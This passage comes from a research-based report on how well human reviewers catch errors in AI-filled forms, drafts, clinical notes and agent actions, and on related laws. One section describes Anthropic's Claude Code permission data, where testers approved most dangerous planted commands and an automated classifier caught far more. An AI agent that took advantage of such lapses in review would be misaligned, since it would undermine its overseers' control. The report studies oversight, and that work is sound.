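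In a separate, hand-graded test, LEADS alone got 66.2% of study characteristics and 56.7% of trial results right. If its answers were about as good in the trial, the two researchers must have corrected many of them. They reported that the model's answers were useful mainly for finding the right place in the paper. Used this way, the model shortens the search, but the researcher still has to read the passage instead of just approving a finished value.

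Several of the same researchers had tested an earlier system, TrialMind. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025) report in *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models* that, in a pilot, data extraction accuracy rose by 23.5% and time fell by 63.4%. These improvements are much larger than those for LEADS, but results from pilots with a handful of people can easily differ this much.

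| Trial | People | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court cases (Worledge and colleagues) | 66 | 88% | 94% | 26% |
| Patient records (Neuse and colleagues) | 4 | 68% | 89% | 62% |
| Published trials, LEADS (Wang and colleagues) | 2 | 80% | 85% | 27% |

All three trials found that people worked faster with AI and were at least as accurate. A serious weakness of the two medical trials is that they had so few participants. Their averages look precise because they cover hundreds of values, but a handful of reviewers can't show how much reviewers differ. If one of the two LEADS researchers had been unusually careful with AI answers, half of the data would reflect her habits. The participants also timed themselves and necessarily knew when they were using AI. The court trial is better on sample size and timing because 66 people took part and its website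 recorded the times.

### Showing the source

The court and hospital systems both showed reviewers where each value came from. The hospital reviewers could click on a value to open the note with the relevant passage highlighted. The court assistant cited quotes and tables, which students could open on the original page.

Language models can produce false citations, so the court assistant checks passages before using them. Software first retrieves the pages most likely to matter for a requirement, and the model picks out quotes and tables from those pages. The software then searches the original file for each one and drops any it can't find. The model writes its recommendation from the passages that remain. This keeps invented quotes from reaching the student, though the student may still see a real quote that doesn't support the recommendation.

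This design makes some errors easier to catch than others. If the software misreads $1,240 as $1,740, a link to the payslip shows the reviewer the right number. If it answers "No" to "Homeless?" and cites a mailing address, the address is real, and a reviewer who checks only that the quote exists will accept the answer. If the software never retrieved a letter that contradicts its answer, it can't cite that letter, and the reviewer sees a value that looks well supported and has no reason to search further.

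A citation gives the reviewer something to check, while an explanation in the model's own words may only be persuasive. Worledge and colleagues describe earlier research in which free-form explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. Explanations that let people compare a recommendation with the evidence can reduce that tendency. This is a good reason to prefer a link to page 3 of a bank statement over a sentence about why the income seems right.

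However, neither trial tested citations on their own. The comparison groups had neither AI nor citations, so the gains may have come from the recommendations, the links or both. A test of citations would give two groups the same AI values, some of them wrong, and show the sources to only one. It would also need to record whether reviewers opened the sources.

### Highlighting what to read

Highlighting saves the reviewer another step by marking the relevant text on the page. Worledge and colleagues cite an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues (2024) in which 206 law students worked with legal complaints. AI highlighting reduced the time they took by 30% without a measurable loss of quality. AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality, possibly because a careful reader has to check a summary against the document, but can rely directly on highlighted text because it is still the original.

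Software can also highlight the parts of its own output that are most likely to be wrong. Researchers at Accenture and MIT tried this with AI-written text and found that people caught more mistakes when doubtful passages were highlighted, though heavy highlighting slowed them down. On a form, the software could color the fields that have low confidence scores. The reviewer would still see all the other fields, unlike in exception review.

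Whether highlighting helps depends on how well the reviewer checks the fields that aren't highlighted. Suppose she normally catches 70% of errors. The software highlights 60% of the wrong values, and she catches 90% of those. She now has to catch at least 40% of the other errors to do as well as before, because 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 40% is 70%. If she starts to assume that fields without highlighting are safe and catches only 20% of the errors there, her overall detection rate drops to 62%.

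This risk is greatest for the errors that reviewers already find hardest to catch. If the AI correctly reads a two-week total but enters it as monthly income, a confidence score won't flag the mistake. The color therefore draws attention to smudged digits and away from misapplied rules. In the emissions experiment, people caught smudged digits 82% of the time without help but mostly missed misapplied rules.

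An office can test its own highlighting with little effort by planting a few errors in uncolored fields and comparing how many its reviewers catch with the color on and off. Testing only the colored fields would almost always make the highlighting look good.

### Person, AI and both together

The court trial is the only experiment here that compares a person, an AI and both together on the same decisions. Students alone made 167 mistakes, the assistant alone made 106, and students with the assistant made 91. Most of the improvement over unaided students came from the assistant. The difference between the assistant alone and students using it was not statistically significant, and on one requirement the assistant did slightly better alone.

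The students must also have introduced at least 39 mistakes by overruling the assistant when it was right. They corrected most of the assistant's 106 mistakes, so at most 52 of the students' 91 mistakes could have come from the assistant. The 39 overruled recommendations are about 3% of those the assistant got right, several times the 0.5% overcorrection rate in the worked examples. The rate is probably lower for simple fields, because reading a number from a payslip leaves less room for doubt than deciding whether a legal document is good enough.

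A person with AI can therefore do much better than a person alone and still be poor at catching the AI's mistakes. Suppose an office has 1,000 fields to fill. A clerk working without AI gets 40 wrong. The AI gets 20 wrong, 10 by misreading digits and 10 by misapplying rules. A reviewer then catches 82% of the misread digits and 31% of the misapplied rules, the rates from the emissions experiment, and changes 0.5% of the correct values to wrong ones.

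| How the office fills the fields | Misread digits left | Misapplied rules left | Errors the reviewer adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk alone | – | – | – | 40 |
| Software alone | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Software with a reviewer | 2 | 7 | 5 | 14 |

The reviewer and the software together make about a third as many errors as the clerk. But the reviewer misses seven of the ten misapplied rules, and review only reduces total errors from 20 to 14. About three-quarters of the improvement over the clerk comes from the software making fewer errors than the clerk even before review.

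An office should compare the last row with the first to decide whether to buy the software, and with the middle row to decide whether to pay for the review. Trials of AI assistance usually report the comparison with the first row, because they are designed to test whether AI helps people. A manager could easily misread a result like "89% with AI, 68% without" as proof that the reviewers are good at checking.

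The remaining errors also differ in kind from a clerk's. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research on language data in which people who corrected software's suggestions made more systematic errors, while those who worked from scratch made more random ones. In the example, the clerk's 40 errors might be spread over many kinds of households. The seven misapplied rules could all affect people who are paid every two weeks, in which case the forms would be more accurate on average but that group would do worse than before.

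Asking a second reviewer to check the same screen is a poor way to find such errors. Beck and colleagues point out that people who see the same suggestion may agree with each other because of it, so high agreement can make the data look better than they are. If two caseworkers both accept the software's figure of $2,480 for monthly income, their agreement doesn't show that the figure is right. To find out how many of these errors get through, an office would have to give some payslips to a caseworker who knows the rule and hasn't seen the software's answer.

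## Evidence from systems in use

Outside an experiment, nobody has a list of the right answers. A tax agency, hospital or software company usually knows only whether people accepted, changed or ignored the software's output, so its records are better evidence of what reviewers do than of how many errors they catch. But the records come from real work with real consequences, and some cover far more decisions than any experiment could.

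### What a prefilled tax return leaves out

More than 45 countries fill in at least part of people's income tax returns, according to an OECD count cited in *Automatic Tax Filing* (Goodman, Lim and colleagues, 2022). In Finland, one of these countries, Kotakorpi and Laamanen used a change in the filing system as a natural experiment, comparing groups that the change created. People who received a partly prefilled return claimed more of the deductions it already listed and fewer of those they had to add themselves. They also reported less of the income they had to add.

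The missing deductions are better evidence than the missing income that people overlook what a form leaves out, because someone who omits a deduction she is entitled to pays more tax, while someone who omits income pays less and may be doing it on purpose. But with most of the form complete, some people may instead have decided that a small deduction wasn't worth the effort, and some of the deductions people used to claim may have been false. Kotakorpi and Laamanen discuss effort, attention and opportunities for evasion as possible explanations.

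The study found no effect on total taxable income or tax paid, probably because the changes offset one another. Fewer self-added deductions raise taxable income, while more prefilled deductions and less self-reported income lower it. A tax agency that monitored only its total revenue could have missed all three changes.

The US federal government did not prefill tax returns, so Goodman and colleagues simulated prefilling for 344,400 real returns from 2019. They worked out what the tax agency could have filled in from the previous year's return and the reports it receives from employers, banks and others. They estimate that 41% to 48% of the prefilled returns would have been accurate. The lower figure is the share of returns on which the calculated tax came within $100 of the amount the taxpayer filed. The higher figure is the share with none of 22 situations that would make the prefilled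 version wrong, such as a new baby or income that nobody reports to the agency.

Accuracy varied widely between lines of the form.

| Type of income | Prefilled amount matched the filed return |
|---|---|
| Wages | 90% |
| Pensions | 81% |
| Capital gains | 44% |
| Self-employment, rent, unemployment benefits and similar | 23% |

Goodman and colleagues treated the filed return as correct, so some of these mismatches are the taxpayers' own mistakes. Even so, the two most common reasons for failure involved income or deductions that the agency lacked full information about. About 16% of taxpayers had self-employment income that didn't match the reports, often because they had other clients or expenses to deduct. Another 11% itemized deductions, such as gifts to charity, that nobody else reports to the agency.

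A taxpayer could check every line of a prefilled return against its source documents, find no mismatch, and still pay the wrong amount. In about two-thirds of the cases that failed the $100 test, the prefilled tax was higher than the tax on the filed return, and the median gap was $4,200. Goodman and colleagues warn that prefilling may nudge people to accept the total unchanged.

Most people with an inaccurate return would need to make only one change or add one schedule. If the tax agency asked about marriages, divorces and children before filling anything in, about 7.6 million more returns would be accurate. On a benefits application, the equivalent is to ask "Does anyone in the household have another job?" before showing the client a completed income section.

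### AI drafts of messages to patients

Many American hospitals let patients message their doctors through a website, and some now use AI to draft the replies. The clinician can edit the draft or write a new reply. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies of such tools. Most were simulations, but a few measured what clinicians did with GPT-4 drafts in live systems.

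Clinicians in three health systems ignored most AI-written drafts. They used 12% of 21,323 drafts in one system and an average of 20% in another. In the third, they used 17.5% at first and 35.8% in a follow-up, after nurses had joined the pilot. That study also found that clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing.

The drafts did not clearly save time either. One study found no change in the time clinicians spent reading messages or writing replies, although their scores for workload and exhaustion fell. In another, reading took longer, replying took as long as before, and the replies were longer. A clinician has to read a draft to decide whether to use it, but can save time only on the drafts she uses. If reading a draft takes 15 seconds and she uses one in five, each draft she uses has to save 75 seconds for her to break even.

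Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) reached similar conclusions in *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which includes 35 studies of AI drafts. Few clinicians used the drafts in live pilots, nearly all drafts needed editing, and measured time savings were inconsistent. The two reviews share several authors and include some of the same studies, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

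Clinicians seem much more critical than the taxpayers who accepted a wrong figure, but part of the difference may be the default. A prefilled tax figure stays on the form unless someone changes it, whereas a clinician has to choose to use an AI draft. Clinicians also write replies every day and may find it easier to write their own than to fix a draft.

A low rate of use doesn't show that clinicians check drafts carefully, because a doctor who reads a draft and rejects it over a mistake leaves the same record as one who never opens it. The drafts that clinicians do use may contain errors. In the experiment with planted mistakes, physicians often sent replies that still contained them. In one simulation in Hu's review, about 7% of drafts for cancer patients posed a risk of severe harm or death, so clinicians need to read every draft carefully, even one that requires little editing.

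These pilots used GPT-4, so clinicians would probably accept more drafts from a current model. The share of drafts with dangerous errors should fall, but clinicians may get used to drafts that need no correction.

### Errors left in clinical notes

AI scribes listen to a consultation and write the clinical note, which the clinician then reviews. In *For the record*, a September 2026 review of these tools, O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues report that human review reduces clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. These figures come from a different technology and a different kind of review, so they don't measure how well doctors correct notes written by AI scribes.

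*Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) examined 217 notes that physicians at two American health care organizations had dictated in 2016. Software turned each recording into text, a professional transcriptionist edited it, and the physician reviewed and signed it. The researchers compared the note at each stage with their own careful transcript of the recording and counted the differences. They classed an error as clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note and so affect the patient's care.

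| Stage | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 138 (63.6%) | 468 | 8,161 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 | 461 |
| After the physician signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 | 328 |

The percentages are shares of notes, not of errors. The transcriptionists cut the number of clinically significant errors by 91%, and the physicians then cut the remaining 41 by about half. Both reductions are net figures, so they don't show whether reviewers introduced new errors, and the physicians' figure is based on only 41 errors.

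A clinic that replaces the transcriptionist with an AI scribe and leaves only the physician's review therefore can't expect to match the 7.8% figure. If physicians had removed the same proportion of the original 468 errors, about half, roughly 240 would have remained. They might have caught a larger share with so many errors to find, but they would also have had far more work.

In one error that remained after both reviews, a physician dictated oxycodone every four hours "PRN" (as needed), but the signed note said only every four hours. The sentence still reads like a normal opioid prescription, but a patient following it would take the drug whether or not she was in pain. The counts for all errors suggest that physicians generally have trouble catching errors like this. They reduced wrong words, numbers and punctuation by 39%, but missing words by only 24% and extra words by 18%. A wrong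 word often produces obvious nonsense, while a sentence with a word missing or added may still make sense.

This problem is harder with AI scribes because they also select what goes in the note. O'Kane and colleagues report that the tools invented content in 1.47% of note sentences and omitted relevant content from 3.45% of transcript sentences. About 44% of the inventions and 17% of the omissions could have changed the patient's diagnosis or treatment. Since a transcript is usually much longer than the note, there were probably more dangerous omissions than dangerous inventions. The doctor has to remember the conversation to notice an omission.

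The evidence on time is also mixed. Most before-and-after studies found that clinicians spent less time on notes, but few had a control group, and the notes often got longer. In a trial that compared two commercial scribes with usual care, only one scribe saved time. In a simulation, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft.

### Approving what an agent does

An AI agent uses tools to act. Nava's *Form-Filling Assistant*, for example, types into a benefits website, while other agents run commands. Anthropic has published usage data on Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. Reviewing a command is different from reviewing an income field, but in both cases a person has to notice the rare bad proposal in a long series of mostly harmless ones.

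Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) describes how people's supervision of Claude Code changes with experience. At the time, the agent asked for approval of each action by default. New users turned these requests off completely in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

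Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but the interruption rate doesn't show whether people stepped in at the right moments. In a sample of interruptions, 32% supplied missing context or a correction, and 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The experienced users also liked the product enough to keep using it, so some may have trusted it from the start.

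Anthropic examined 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them. Involvement fell from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for complex ones. Only 0.8% of the actions, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An AI model made these classifications, and it had no access to any review that happened later in those companies' own systems.

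By August, Anthropic had decided to stop asking users to approve every action. According to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests turned off. But when the agent presented a plan instead of a single command, users rejected it 39% of the time.

The company also tested how well people check permission requests. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Once per session, it replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

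An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. A person caught only six that it missed, so having a person check every command as well would have raised the total to 943. Reviewers contributed much more in the court trial, where students corrected most of the assistant's mistakes.

Anthropic sells the product and benefits when people use it with fewer interruptions, so an independent test would be more convincing. The testers also worked in a practice environment where they had little to lose, and programmers might check a command more carefully if it could delete their own files. The published comparison counts the dangerous commands each side caught but not the safe ones each side wrongly blocked, so it gives no overcorrection rate.

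The new default is a form of exception review. The classifier lets routine actions through and is meant to stop those that are destructive, irreversible or outside the user's systems. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Nava's rule that only a person may submit a benefits application is stricter but has a similar rationale, because submission is the step that is hard to undo.

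### What a 97% approval rate can mean

A high approval rate alone can't show whether the software is nearly always right or the reviewers approve nearly everything. In the cost rule's symbols, the share of fields reviewers approve is (1 − p) × (1 − f) + p × (1 − d), and many combinations of error rate (p), detection rate (d) and overcorrection rate (f) give the same share. In the table, three offices each review 1,000 fields and approve 970.

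| | Wrong values | Wrong values rejected | Right values rejected | Errors approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good software, careful reviewers | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Weaker software, hurried reviewers | 100 | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| Poor software, reviewers who reject at random | 200 | 6 | 24 | 194 |

The approval rate also barely changes when reviewers stop paying attention. Suppose one permission request in 1,000 is dangerous. If the share that users catch drops from 17% to 5%, as it did over Anthropic's long sessions, users approve only about 12 more requests per 100,000. That increase would be too small to notice on a chart, even though users would miss 95% of the dangerous requests instead of 83%.

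The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that the same users can be critical when a proposal is worth reading. But users may reject a good plan because they have changed their minds, and the plans may have been worse than the commands. To separate the AI's error rate from the reviewers' detection rate, an office needs to plant errors or have a second reviewer blindly check a random sample of approved items.

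### How much organizations say they check

Many organizations use most of their AI output without checking it. Accounting Today's *Humans* cites a McKinsey survey in which 27% of respondents at organizations that use generative AI said employees review all of the content before using it. A similar share said employees review 20% or less. The article doesn't give the survey's date, so these figures may be out of date.

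The respondents were also describing what their colleagues do, and "review" could mean anything from a glance to a comparison with the source. A low figure isn't always bad, since an organization that uses AI mainly for internal summaries might sensibly check a fifth of them. An organization that checks everything may do it so quickly that it catches very little. A more useful survey would measure which outputs people check and how many errors they find.

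Accounting Today also describes an error that manual review caught. A medical organization's AI misread a unit field while ordering supplies and was about to order 20 cases of gloves instead of 20 boxes. The number was right but the unit was wrong, which is the same kind of mistake as entering two weeks' pay as monthly income.

### More applications for the same reviewers

AI also helps applicants, which can leave an office with more to check and no more staff. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) collected 84 cases from 11 jurisdictions in which a public service received more requests, or longer and more complex ones, and a credible source attributed the change to AI. Government officials did so in 58 of them. Courts and legal services account for 19 cases and benefits for nine.

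Schmitz and colleagues don't claim to have measured how much of the increase AI caused. Some of the increases began before ChatGPT came out, and officials may blame AI for growth that has other causes. The collection also probably misses many AI-filled forms with short, structured fields, because they look the same as forms that a person completed. Officials recognize AI mostly by its writing style, and 87% of the cases involve generated text.

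Requests became longer or more complex in 76 cases and more numerous in 50, with both changes in 42. In Media Drum World's *AI clog* (2026), which relays reporting by The Guardian, a representative of British council lawyers said that a typical complaint to a council used to run to about two pages and is now around ten times as long. Some complaints cite foreign or invented laws, so the reader also has to check the references.

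The same article reports that new individual claims to British employment tribunals rose by 28% in a year, to 14,000 between April and June 2026, though it doesn't show how many of them involved AI. At a benefits office, a reviewer who spends six hours a day on checks can give five minutes each to 72 applications. If applications rose by 28%, she would have to cut each check to less than four minutes or leave about 20 households waiting every day. In the terms of the cost rule, shorter checks probably lower the detection rate, while the delays raise the cost of a check.

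Some of the additional applications come from people who always qualified but found the process too hard, which is a benefit. Nava estimates that American families left $228 billion in benefits unclaimed across seven programs in 2022. Fees or compulsory appointments will reduce an office's workload, but Schmitz and colleagues warn that such barriers discourage poorer and less digitally skilled people most. Governments had added barriers of some kind in 14 of the 84 cases and introduced their own AI tools in 21.

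Changing the form is slower but may help both sides. TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer’* reports that some organizations are considering word limits or templates in place of an open text box. A reviewer can check a date, an amount and an attached payslip much faster than find the same facts in 20 pages of legal argument. But a template has no space for facts its designers didn't expect, so a person with an unusual case may need the text box.

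### How data matching became fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency used software that did more than fill in values. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) decided whether people qualified for benefits and whether recipients had committed fraud. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that innocent people were accused and fined tens of thousands of dollars. MiDAS was not a language model, but anyone who checks AI-filled forms would recognize its main mistake.

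The agency averaged a person's wages for a three-month quarter across all of its weeks. Suppose a woman earned $1,300 a week for four weeks, lost her job, and claimed unemployment benefits for the other nine. Her $5,200 in wages would average $400 a week over the 13 weeks, so she would appear to have worked throughout the nine weeks for which she truthfully reported no wages. A reviewer who compared the quarterly total with the employer's records would find no mismatch, because the total is correct but doesn't show which weeks she worked.

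In August 2015, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped making fraud findings automatically and left them to trained staff. It then re-examined old cases. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the results for the first 14,454 of 28,000 cases. The agency upheld 7,582 findings and overturned 6,872, or 47.5%. One faulty rule, which averaged wages, accounted for 72% of the reversals, or nearly 5,000 cases.

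A reversal doesn't prove that the person was innocent. The US Department of Labor had disallowed the averaging, so the agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied a week-by-week breakdown, which many were reluctant to do. The 47.5% is better understood as the share of fraud findings that the agency couldn't support on review, which is still a serious problem.

A review before the accusation would have cost little compared with the harm. If a trained employee earns $36 an hour and spends 30 minutes on each case, each review costs $18. Even if only one finding in ten were wrong and she caught half of those, the review would break even at a loss of about $360 per error, ignoring overcorrection, and the fines alone could be many times that.

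But adding a human reviewer would not have been enough. An employee who accepted the averaging rule would have confirmed nearly all of those 5,000 findings, just as participants in the emissions experiment missed most misapplied rules. The employee would have needed weekly wage records, or instructions not to infer fraud without them.

The claimant knew which weeks she had worked, but the agency made it hard for her to correct the record. The state's Auditor General found in April 2016 that the agency needed to explain better why it was accusing people of fraud, FOX 17 reported. A claimant who isn't told which wages and weeks an accusation is based on can't tell which figure to dispute.

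The agency finished its review of the fraud cases in August 2017, two years after it had stopped the automatic findings. By then it was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Refunds don't make up for what households went without in the meantime. In December 2023, the agency was still planning to replace an "antiquated" computer system from the same period, according to Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023).

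The agency misjudged the stakes because comparing wage records is a routine task, and it let the result trigger a serious penalty with little or no human review. The same comparison would have been fairly harmless if a mismatch had led only to a letter listing the weeks in question and asking the claimant whether she had worked in them. She could have corrected a wrong average in a few minutes by mail.

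## What laws and official guidance require

Michigan's agency put people back in charge of fraud findings only after it had sent out thousands of accusations. Several governments now try to prevent this with rules that set how much human review a system needs before it is used. Most of these rules require more review when the stakes are higher, but few address whether reviewers catch errors.

### How four governments tie review to stakes

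The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (June 2026), a two-page document for state agencies, has the plainest of these rules. It defines human review as complete when a responsible person confirms that an output is factually correct and appropriate for its use, and that they are willing to stand behind it.

For low-risk uses, meaning internal work that doesn't affect anyone's rights, the reviewer has to scan the output and verify any facts that would cause harm if wrong, including names, dates, amounts, policy citations and conclusions. For repetitive work such as text recognition, checking a sample may be enough. Agencies often don't need a new log, because sending a document, approving it or closing a ticket can serve as the record. Before releasing anything, the reviewer should be able to say honestly that if it is wrong, "it's on me". For higher-risk uses, each agency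 has to work out a more detailed plan with concrete safeguards.

Canada's rule for federal departments, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, is much more formal. It sorts systems into four impact levels, from Level I, where decisions tend to have brief, reversible effects, to Level IV, where the effects tend to be permanent. Under the directive's 2024 text, software may decide alone at Levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. Canada amended the directive in June 2025, and human involvement still rises with the impact level, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, updated in May 2026.

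Departments find a system's level by answering 65 questions about its risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about what they have done to reduce that risk. If they earn at least 80% of the points for reducing risk, they can deduct 15% from the risk score. For example, a system with 98 risk points, or 58% of the maximum, is in Level III. The deduction lowers its score to 49%, which is Level II, where the 2024 text does not require a person to make the final decision. Some of the points for reducing risk come from consultations and privacy measures, which do not correct errors such as a wrong income figure.

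The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer, so an unknown risk counts as a small one. This is the opposite of Lijo's advice to err towards suspicion when the software's accuracy is uncertain.

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework*, a voluntary guide whose second edition appeared in 2020, includes a four-square matrix for deciding how closely people should be involved with an AI system. An organization places its system on the matrix according to the probability and severity of harm. It should also consider whether the harm can be reversed and whether involving a person is practical.

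New Zealand's business ministry, MBIE, advises companies in *Use and outputs* that a low-risk system, such as one that suggests films, may not need human review. It says a person should always be involved in big decisions about money, health or the law, though this can mean reviewing only the high-risk or low-confidence results. The Ministry for Regulation asks more of regulators, whose reviewers should have to question the software's outputs instead of simply confirming them. It also says someone should periodically examine how the reviewers work and how the software performs.

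| | At the lowest level | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Oregon | Scan the output and verify harmful facts; a sample may do for repetitive work | A detailed review plan and concrete safeguards for the particular use |
| Canada (2024 text) | Software may decide alone; no peer review or notice to clients | A person makes the final decision; at least two experts review the system; staff take recurring training; the Treasury Board approves it |
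| Singapore | Software may act without a person | A person decides, with the software's advice |
| New Zealand (businesses) | No check may be necessary | A person is always involved |

Singapore's matrix comes closest to the cost rule, because multiplying its two scales gives the expected loss if nobody checks. But it leaves out the effect of checking, and a quick look at the output of very accurate software can add more errors than it removes. Requiring a person whenever severity is high could therefore make the entries less accurate, unless the rule also requires a better check.

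A serious decision may need a person for reasons other than accuracy, such as to hear about circumstances that the form has no field for or to explain a refusal. These are good reasons to have a caseworker talk to the client, but they don't justify asking the caseworker to approve a prefilled field.

The four approaches also mostly rate the stakes of whole systems or decisions, although the stakes vary between fields on the same form. Oregon partly avoids this problem by directing the reviewer to the facts that would do harm.

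### The European exemption for minor tasks

The EU AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk systems. Its list of high-risk uses includes evaluating whether someone is eligible for essential public benefits, but a system with a listed use can be exempt from the high-risk category if it performs a minor task. The European Commission's *Article 6* gives four conditions for this exemption, any one of which is enough.

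- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of an activity that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a task that only prepares for an assessment.

The software's provider decides whether the software qualifies. Article 6(4) requires the provider to document its reasons before selling the software or putting it into service (text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya).

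The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples of what might and might not count as a narrow procedural or preparatory task. Sorting school applications by the grade applied for is a narrow procedural task, but labeling documents as "useful" or "less useful" isn't, because it involves a judgment about the evidence. Giving an official general references to the relevant law can be preparatory, but recommending an outcome in a particular case can't.

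The exemption never applies to software that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate aspects of their lives such as health, behavior or economic situation. Copying a client's income from a payslip is not profiling because it involves no evaluation. Predicting her next month's earnings from her past shifts probably would count as profiling, so a system that did this to assess her eligibility would be high-risk even if the prediction filled only one field.

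The European Commission published these guidelines as a draft on 19 May 2026. It aims to finalize them by the end of the year, according to *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. Even the final version won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

A provider can't avoid the high-risk label just by requiring a person to approve the output. According to the European Commission, human involvement matters only as evidence that the software's task is procedural or preparatory. If approval were enough, any provider could avoid the label by adding an approve button.

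But several of the draft's exempt examples depend on a human check. One is a chatbot that gives a case handler facts about an applicant, such as her age, and another is a system that summarizes medical reports the handler uses to grant or refuse healthcare benefits. Both qualify partly because the handler must review the underlying information before deciding. Once a system is exempt, however, the Act's duty to make human oversight effective no longer applies to it, so the Act does not ensure that this review is effective.

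### What the oversight duty covers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) says this appears to be the first rule in EU law to name a cognitive bias.

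Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the EU AI Act's specific duty about automation bias, which applies only to the provider, falls on the wrong party. The provider controls the screen, but automation bias also depends on the reviewer's motivation and on how her organization arranges the work. A software company can warn caseworkers not to trust its figures too much, but only the benefits office decides how many applications each of them handles a day. Article 26 does require the office to choose overseers with the necessary skills.

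They also doubt that anyone could enforce the duty, because proving that a reviewer relied too much on the software often requires knowing the right answer. This is a serious obstacle for asylum or parole decisions but a smaller one for forms, because the office can plant a wrong figure and see whether the reviewer corrects it. An authority could ask for such a test, which would be much better evidence than a training certificate.

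None of these duties applies yet, because an amending law, the AI Omnibus, has postponed them from August 2026. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that they will apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone high-risk systems, including those for benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products.

### When a person has taken part in a decision

Data protection law instead focuses on whether software made the decision alone. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorizes. A refusal of food assistance has such an effect, so an office that wants to avoid the rule needs a person to take part in the decision.

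European data protection authorities explained in 2018 guidelines that a token approval isn't enough. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Having a person at the end of the process may not be enough either. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. The same problem could arise if a caseworker relies heavily on a score for eligibility. A prefilled income figure is less likely to raise it, because the figure records a fact about the client rather than a prediction.

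The UK had nearly the same rule until this year. Freshfields' *UK data reforms unpacked* describes the old version as largely prohibiting such decisions. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Organizations may now let software make most significant decisions alone, as long as they tell the people affected and allow them to comment, contest the decision and have a person intervene.

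These requirements don't apply to a decision that had "meaningful human involvement". The Act doesn't fully define this term, but it requires organizations to consider how far the decision relies on profiling. It also lets the government specify by regulation what counts. Chambers and Partners' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* gives employers a practical test. A person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change the outcome.

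The same Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives nobody an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. An approve button that someone presses without thinking would be enough to avoid this. The Act words the test differently for everyone else, which suggests that other offices have to show what the person did with the opportunity.

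Many offices may struggle to show this. In a May impact assessment, the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO (2026), reports evidence of inconsistent practice on meaningful human involvement. It had opened a consultation on new guidance in March.

The distinction matters most for sensitive data. Under the UK Act, software may not make a significant decision on its own if the decision is based even partly on health data, unless the person explicitly consents or the decision meets strict conditions about public interest and legal authority. If a caseworker approves every disability claim without looking at it, the office may have unlawfully automated those decisions.

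Even careful review of a form may not count as human involvement in the decision that follows. Suppose a caseworker checks every field on an application, corrects two of them and submits it. A program then calculates that the household earns too much and sends a refusal. Nobody took part in refusing the claim, so the office would have a weak argument that the caseworker's review of the data exempts it from the rules on automated decisions.

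Exception review and sampling have a similar limit, because the law applies to each decision separately. If people review 1,000 of 10,000 applications and software decides the rest, the other 9,000 decisions have had no human involvement, even if a random sample shows that nearly all of them were right. The office could still do this in the UK with the required safeguards, but in the EU only if one of the exceptions applied.

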